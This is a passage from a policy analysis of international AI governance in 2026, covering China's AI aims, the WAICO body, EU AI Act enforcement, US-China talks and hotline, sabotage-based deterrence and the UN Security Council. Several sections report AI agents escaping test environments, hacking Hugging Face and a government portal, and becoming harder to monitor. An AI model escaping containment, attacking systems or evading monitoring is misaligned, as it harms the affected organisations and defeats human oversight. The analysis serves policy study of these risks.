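The AI+ plan is good evidence for the first view, because its targets measure adoption rather than the ability of the best model. Werbach also thinks China treats AI as a means rather than an end. The guidance against buying Nvidia chips fits this view too, because a government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably want its companies to have the best chips available, even if that hurt domestic chipmakers. It would have more reason to accept slower progress now in return for independence later if it expected decades of ordinary industrial competition.

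The evidence for the second view comes mostly from the companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at all kinds of tasks. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final aim. His company was then spending 380 billion yuan over three years on AI infrastructure. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, also called in April 2023 for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", a much less dramatic goal.

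Public evidence suggests that the Chinese state's priority is wide use of AI, while some Chinese companies aim to build superintelligence. This evidence does not rule out a secret government project. The two aims overlap, since factories and laboratories benefit from more capable models, and the data centers that China builds to serve millions of users could later train a frontier model.

If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, a ban on superintelligence would take away little that it values. Pacing would take away more if the limits on compute also covered the chips that run finished models for businesses. A focus on wide use would make the race more like a stag hunt, in which each side mainly needs confidence that the other will stop. But leaders who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to let foreign inspectors into their data centers to prevent it.

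If China's leaders are racing for superintelligence, the situation is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, and a Chinese promise to stop would be worth little without a good chance of detecting violations. Even if they are not racing now, they could start quickly, for example after an American model showed a decisive military advantage. An agreement would therefore be easier to negotiate before such a demonstration than after it, and it would need to cover China's ability to train large models as well as its current intentions.

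### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, China proposed its own institution for governing AI internationally, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Eight more signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that the original 29 included no member of the G7 or the European Union, and the United States has not joined.

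The agreement creates WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, and covers its structure, decision-making procedure and terms of membership. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO's aim as promoting cooperation and keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". A Xinhua article from July 19 lists three priorities: helping developing countries build their AI abilities, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. It also calls WAICO a platform for exchange and says membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development.

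That wording allows constraints that members consider necessary, but nothing China has announced gives WAICO the power to inspect a data center, limit a training run or punish a member. Its priorities include joint research and technology for countries that have little of it, which would increase the use of AI. Even a binding rule would do little to stop the race, because China appears to be the only member with frontier companies, and Beijing can already give those companies orders.

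WAICO was still being set up in November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, according to Yicai, Guo said China was the first country to ratify it and would keep working to get the organization running. Russia's government then accepted the agreement by decree, the broadcaster Vesti reported on November 18. The Russian business site Klerk.ru lists November 26 as the effective date of both the decree and the agreement, so it is unclear whether the agreement itself is in force or only Russia's acceptance of it.

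Members have started to meet anyway. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a first summit in Beijing at which Iran proposed a department for AI ethics. Iran also called for affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, and for action against the military use of AI. Of these, access is by far the closest to WAICO's purpose. The Business Times argues that even without any formal authority, the organization could shape how the world adopts AI, for instance if members build their public services on Chinese models. This would help China compete with the United States for customers and influence, giving both countries a reason to move faster.

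In November, while the two governments were discussing AI directly, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that observers see WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, Trump's initiative to secure supplies of chips and AI technology against China. If the United States joined, both leading AI powers would belong to one organization, but they would still have to negotiate any limit on training, and a way to verify it, from scratch.

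## The European Union's power to block AI models from its market

The European Union (EU) has the legal power over AI companies that WAICO lacks. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the 27 member states, wherever the company is based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect the most capable models, fine their developers and order models off the European market. The Act is the strongest binding AI law outside the United States and China, but a company can mostly avoid it by not offering its model to European customers.

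### What the Commission can order

The powers cover *general-purpose* models, which can perform many tasks and include every frontier model. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, the same threshold that Sanders and Casar chose for their pause. Developers of these models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from hackers.

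The Commission's AI Office normally starts with a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the answers are not good enough, the office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office demand the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The office can also make the developer stop logging what the testers do, which would make it harder for the developer to study the tests and train the model to pass them.

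Amodei offers his embedded evaluators similar access voluntarily, but a company cannot lawfully refuse the Commission. The Commission also appoints any outside experts and must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer in the past 12 months. This partly addresses Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the industry, although the requirement covers past contracts and not the jobs an expert may hope to get.

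Article 93 gives the European Commission its strongest powers. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores a request. It can also negotiate first and then make the developer's promises legally binding, which nobody can do under the White House Accord.

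The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The US Commerce Department did not have to show any violation before it restricted Fable 5 in June.

Withdrawal works best for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the Commission cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

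### What a fine would cost

A fine for breaking these rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only when turnover is below €500 million. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring.

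A fine of €1.5 billion would be less than 2% of the $100 billion that OpenAI's chief executive projected for a single future training run. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $12 billion. Alphabet spent about $91 billion that year on data centers and other capital investment.

The fine also looks small next to what a company could gain by disobeying. If defying the Commission raised the value of a trillion-dollar company by 0.2%, or $2 billion, the gain would exceed a €1.5 billion fine. The Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept disobeying, but each case would take months. A developer gets at least 21 days just to respond to the preliminary findings.

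If a company with €50 billion in turnover earns a fifth of it in the EU, a complete block would cost it €10 billion a year in revenue, more than six times the maximum fine. The threat is weaker if the Commission blocks only the newest model, because the company can keep selling Europeans the previous one.

### Models that never reach the market

The Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a model reaches the market. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If an American company built a frontier model only for the Pentagon, or a Chinese company built one only for the People's Liberation Army, the Commission would have no authority over it. The exemption ends if the company also sells the system to ordinary customers.

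The research exclusion does not exempt all pre-release work on a model that eventually goes on sale in Europe. *Generally Speaking* (2025), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and that the duties apply throughout that life. A company that plans to sell in Europe therefore has a reason to manage risks and keep records during training. Article 93 does not mention stopping the training.

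Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. The law firm Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives two examples. A model that a financial company's staff use to prepare investment advice counts as being on the market because it affects clients, even though they never use it themselves. The Act does not cover a model that helps employees write internal reports.

A model that Anthropic or OpenAI uses to help build the next one falls between the two. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues that frontier companies generally build such models into working systems, and that this should count as placing them on the market. But the Act's preamble excludes purely internal uses that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could say that its current products work without the research model, and the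 Commission could reply that the next product depends on it. No court has ruled on this, and the company's argument seems stronger while the model stays in a laboratory in California.

Even if the Commission won, it could not withdraw a model that had never been released in Europe. It would have to demand safeguards and threaten a fine. That might work against OpenAI, which sells many other models in Europe, but a company with no European business could ignore it. The Act therefore gives the Commission little power over recursive self-improvement, which a company can pursue for months without releasing anything.

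The attack on Hugging Face showed how much these exclusions matter. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but will if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

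The Commission's position is sensible as policy but legally uncertain. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials with human participants. An agent that accidentally breaks out of its test environment does not fit that description well. The position would also let the Commission act only after an escape, when the damage may already be done. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

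### The first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. Borak (2026) reported them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the August 29 date given in another account must be too late.

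Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor use. The other, larger group went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. It concerned copyright and transparency, which have little to do with slowing the race. Arab48 (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

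In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control and recursive self-improvement. The panel consists of 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to systemic risks.

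Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked the companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

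By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or taken a frontier model off the market under these powers. Four months is too short to call this a failure. In an open letter, three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and market removal. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs its own way to verify claims about compute and test results.

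The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could report things that no questionnaire would reveal. But the office is small, and in June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They have to monitor dozens of developers, several of which spend more in a week than the office could spend in a year.

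### American pressure

The Trump administration sees European technology rules as an attack on American companies. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. In response, Trump spoke of "robbing" and a "very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A year earlier he had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

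The Commission sent its requests for documents to the AI companies a month after the Google fine, so Trump's remarks did not stop it from investigating. But blocking GPT-6 Astra or Claude would be a much bigger provocation than requesting documents, and nobody knows whether the Commission would risk a trade war over it.

Europe also depends on the models it would block. Members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July about American control over access to frontier models, as White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. A Commission order to withdraw a model would cut off European businesses, as Washington's export order did in June when it took Fable 5 offline. That disruption makes a withdrawal order hard to justify unless the danger is obvious.

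The EU has some leverage, including Dutch control over the machines that make advanced chips. It also hopes for more cooperation from Washington now that Democrats have won Congress. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said after the election that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global AI rules but would take time.

### A shared market for the middle powers

Other countries could make a European block more costly for AI companies by joining it. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and pre-release safety tests. Their plan, summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa alongside EU members. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

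The EU, India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil would together be a large market. They have about 2.3 billion people and produced roughly $34 trillion in 2025, slightly more than the United States. But economic output overstates their importance to AI companies. Many of India's huge number of users pay little or nothing, and OpenAI gave away a year of its cheaper subscription there in late 2025.

These countries' current laws are also far weaker than the EU's. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Japan's 2025 law has no fines, and India decided that year that it did not need a separate AI law yet. Each would have to pass legislation that Washington would probably oppose, and Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense.

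Companies would probably accept tests rather than leave the EU market. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes and returned within about a month. In May 2023, Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the Act.

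A company can also leave the EU market in part, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its open-weight models, citing unpredictable regulation. The law makes this fairly easy. A developer can avoid the legal duties attached to a model by clearly excluding its use and distribution in the EU, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*.

Market access is much better suited to enforcing safety standards than to enforcing a pause. Suppose a company with €50 billion in annual turnover earns 30% of it, or €15 billion, in the coalition's countries. A 30-day test before each release would cost the company very little, because it could keep selling its previous model in the meantime. If the coalition instead told the company to stop training anywhere in the world, it would have to choose between that revenue and its place in the race. It might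 well give up the revenue, or ask Trump to threaten tariffs.

It would also bind Chinese AI companies less, because they have much less revenue to lose than their American rivals and do much of their business at home. A Chinese startup with a turnover of €300 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, and the Commission would struggle to collect it if the startup had no office or bank account in the EU. ByteDance and Alibaba are more exposed, because TikTok and AliExpress earn money in Europe. Brazil, which has signed up to WAICO, may also not want to shut out Chinese models.

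Italy's dispute with DeepSeek went very differently from its dispute with OpenAI. When the same regulator asked DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered the chatbot blocked, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer of the most advanced models from the AI Act's safety duties. But if DeepSeek clearly excluded Europe in its license and a European company built a product on the model anyway, the European company would become the responsible provider. The Commission could then fine that company, but DeepSeek could continue training models in China.

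## The US-China dialogue on AI of autumn 2026

The US and Chinese governments could together bind nearly every frontier AI company, which the European Union cannot do. In September 2026 the two governments set up regular talks on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about incidents. In November, according to the American side, Trump and Xi also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has promised to slow AI development.

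### What the two governments announced

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

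The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own statement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical on AI.

| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
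| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Limits on training | None | None |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. China's foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This difference in wording does no harm while the two sides are just talking, but it could cause trouble in a binding agreement, because a promise not to build superintelligence would mean little if one side used nearly the same word for an ordinary chatbot.

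Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump told reporters the next day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above the seven-month average that Epoch AI found. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

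### Who leads the talks, and whether they have met

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Officials are preparing the AI talks within the same framework as the trade negotiations.

The previous attempt worked differently. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, the two governments met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's North America department led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on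 climate, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing risk.

Both sides called the Geneva meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, 2024). In August 2024, China's account of a meeting between Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, mentioned a second round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024). But the channel lapsed after Biden left office.

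Bessent and He are more senior than the Geneva negotiators and have other reasons to keep meeting. But the arrangement ties AI safety to tariffs and chip sales, so either side could cancel a safety meeting to gain leverage in trade talks. The trade truce was due to expire on November 10, and in September the two governments extended it by only two months.

It is unclear how many times the dialogue has met. Before the summit, Reuters' sources expected AI talks in mid-September, the first on AI alone since Trump's return, but a White House official denied that any were planned, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) then described "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during the trade consultations. United Daily News counts these as the first round, which fits both governments' references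 to a "next" exchange. On October 8, however, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the *first* meeting would be. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 for the next round. On November 24, Gilad Abiri still described the meeting as upcoming in a Caixin opinion piece. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

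In a speech in New York on November 10, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Shared testing methods would be useful if the countries ever negotiated a limit on capability, because they would have to agree on how to measure it. They do not agree now, as the conflicting estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag show.

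The Chinese side seems to want more detail on incidents. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?") lists three possible topics: a common scale for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. The rules would cover which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A consequence for failing to report would be the arrangement's first penalty, though neither government has publicly proposed one.

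### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to Rediff (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems.

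The leaders could agree on a written statement when they wanted to. That same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the other, in which neither side launches a "major military operation" without human involvement. Suppose a general approves an attack by 500 drones, and software then picks their targets for a week. That would satisfy the second version but probably violate the first. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government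 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders could hardly monitor it, because a missile that a person approved looks the same as one a computer launched.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi set a precedent in Lima by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Shenzhen version covers many more weapons, but both militaries may be unwilling to go that far. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. The Pentagon is moving in the same direction. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous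 Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*.

Even a detailed and well-monitored version would not slow the race, because it would govern how armies use AI, not how capable AI becomes. Bessent separated the two, saying of the race that "we must stay ahead." Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

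### What a hotline can and cannot do

The incident channel addresses the narrower danger that one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack. This year OpenAI's agents broke into a government portal in Australia, an American ally. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that agents in its infrastructure were not part of a deliberate attack. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction".

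The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, once did this. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American carrier planes heading for the area were going to investigate the attack, not to join the war.

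Such a message helps less if a guilty government would send it too. Suppose agents on American servers break into a Chinese power company, and Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Washington calls to say it was an accident. If Washington would make that call 90% of the time after a real accident and 50% of the time after a deliberate attack, the call lowers Beijing's estimate to about 19%. If Washington also sends convincing server logs, and would manage both the call and the logs 90% of the time after an accident but only 10% of the time after a deliberate attack, the estimate falls to about 5%. The logs would therefore reassure Beijing much more than the call alone, but a frontier company's logs may reveal how it builds its models, and Trump has said he does not want to open that up.

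A hotline also makes silence more alarming. With the same numbers, Beijing's estimate rises from 30% to about 68% if no call comes. But Washington may not have called because it doesn't know what happened. No general federal law requires American companies to report such accidents, and California normally gives them 15 days to report. A channel between governments will work badly until each government can learn about an incident from its own companies within hours.

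The AI channel would also work only if someone answered it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which could help if an AI accident involved weapons.

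*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a fuller arrangement, with shared definitions of incidents, routine exchanges of information, procedures for notifying the other side, and a joint review after each incident. The review would be especially valuable because it would let each side compare what the other said during a crisis with what turned out to be true. A government that had lied would then find it harder to reassure the other side in the next crisis.

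None of this would detect a country training a forbidden model, because a hotline carries only what the sender chooses to report, and a country that cheats would not report it. The hotline passes none of the five tests for stopping a race, though it could make a race less likely to end in an accidental war.

### Deterrence in place of an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the two countries could restrain each other without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

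Their argument starts with a country that sees its rival about to build superintelligence. The rival may gain overwhelming military power if it succeeds, and everyone is in danger if it loses control of the system. The threatened country would rather sabotage the project than risk either outcome. Each side knows this about the other, so neither makes a bid for dominance that it expects to lose. The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position.

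A state could escalate sabotage in steps, starting with spying and then secretly damaging training runs, for instance through hacked software or an insider. If that failed, it could openly attack power plants or data centers with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. To make the threats safer, Hendrycks and his colleagues recommend that governments make these steps clear to each other in advance and build large data centers far from cities.

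This idea is attractive largely because it requires neither trust nor a treaty, and Washington and Beijing are short of both. It also fits what leaders say. Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", and a rival who believes him has a strong reason to stop the United States from winning it.

A threat to attack an AI project deters only if the other side believes the attacker would carry it out. Suppose China thinks an American project has a 10% chance of producing dominance, which would do China 100 units of harm. Its expected loss is 10. If retaliation for bombing the data center would do China 20 units of harm, it would not attack. At a 30% chance of dominance, the expected loss is 30, so an attack makes sense if it is sure to work. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the project, it prevents an average loss of 15, which is less than the harm from retaliation, so China would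 again hold back. A country would therefore attack only late, when dominance looked likely, and only if it was confident of success.

A country would also have to detect its rival's bid for superintelligence in time. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) raised this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Satellites can find a large data center but cannot tell whether its chips are serving customers or automating AI research. A country could therefore underestimate its rival and act too late, or overestimate it and attack an ordinary commercial project. Hendrycks and his colleagues rely on espionage to solve this problem, which is somewhat plausible because frontier companies employ thousands of people and have had serious security flaws. But Anthropic and others are now working hard to fix those flaws, and security that protects model weights from theft also hides progress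 from the rival that is supposed to deter it.

Sabotage may not delay AI development much either. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training, so a crash sets them back by the work done since the last copy plus the time for repairs. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. China would have to delay all the leading American companies by about seven months just to catch up. A defender of deterrence can answer that the delays from repeated sabotage add up, and that fear of missile strikes would provide the remaining deterrence. Yet firing missiles at a data center in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Nuclear deterrence also rests on terrible threats, but a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI models improve a little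 every few weeks and no single release seems to justify a war.

Governments could try to define a red line, such as handing AI research over to AI entirely. They would need to discuss it in advance, and the dialogue is a good place to do so. They would also need the hotline even more, because a state that secretly damaged its rival's training run could blame an escaped agent, and a real escaped agent could be mistaken for sabotage. Deterrence is therefore a poor substitute for talks. If it works at all, it would discourage only a final sprint to superintelligence, not the months of ordinary racing before it.

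Wang no longer sounds content with the course of events. In a November 22 essay quoted by VOA, he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity would keep control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people. He called on AI researchers to depart from the "default path", though he still runs AI at a company that has not endorsed slowing down.

### Whether the dialogue could lead to arms control

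Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. The same confidence gives Trump little reason to accept limits, and Kratsios has ruled out anything resembling global control.

More hopeful observers mostly expect modest gains. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, according to ThePrint. He adds that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Samm Sacks of New America expects limited results but considers a channel for sharing observations an important start. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing values the working-level contacts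 because they could outlast the friendship between the two presidents, which would be an improvement on the Geneva talks.

Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, would begin with criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is sensible because neither government loses anything in the race by stopping them. Abiri would go further and have the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required the same tests, neither could complain that safety was putting it behind the other. These rules would apply to the release of systems but not to their training.

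The Cold War precedent is partly encouraging. In August 1963, less than two months after agreeing on their hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two countries could already detect most such explosions from a distance. They left underground tests out of the treaty, largely because they could not agree on inspections, and went on testing underground for decades. A training run inside a data center resembles an underground test because it is hard to verify without inspections.

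## The United Nations Security Council and General Assembly

The United Nations (UN) has 193 member countries, and its Security Council can give any of them legally binding orders. The Council could forbid the United States and China to train more capable AI models, but either country can veto such an order. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, but the Assembly can only recommend that countries slow AI development.

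### The Charter and the veto

The Council has 15 members. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The UN Charter, the organization's founding treaty, sets out the steps the Council takes from identifying a danger to giving an order.

Under Article 39, the Council decides whether something is a threat to international peace, and it interprets that term freely. In 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to peace, although that resolution requested action rather than ordering it. The Council could also declare a race to superintelligence a threat to peace.

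Article 41 then lets the Council order measures short of force, such as cutting off trade or communications. The Council could tell every country to ban training runs above a certain size and to stop selling chips to any country that allowed them. If such measures are inadequate, Article 42 permits military action. All members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter generally bars the UN from intervening in a country's internal affairs, but it makes an exception for these enforcement measures, so the United States could not object that OpenAI's data centers are a domestic matter.

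Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it. In June 2025, the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that the other 14 members supported. A country involved in a dispute must abstain from votes to recommend a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States and China could therefore each veto a finding that their own AI projects threaten peace, and any penalty for continuing them. Either could also block an attempt to abolish the veto, because amending the Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members.

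### What the Council can do when the great powers agree

The Council is much more powerful when no permanent member is the target. In early 2004 it became public that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from *non-state actors*, meaning people and groups that act without a government's lawful authority. Each country must outlaw the acquisition or use of these weapons by such actors, secure dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports.

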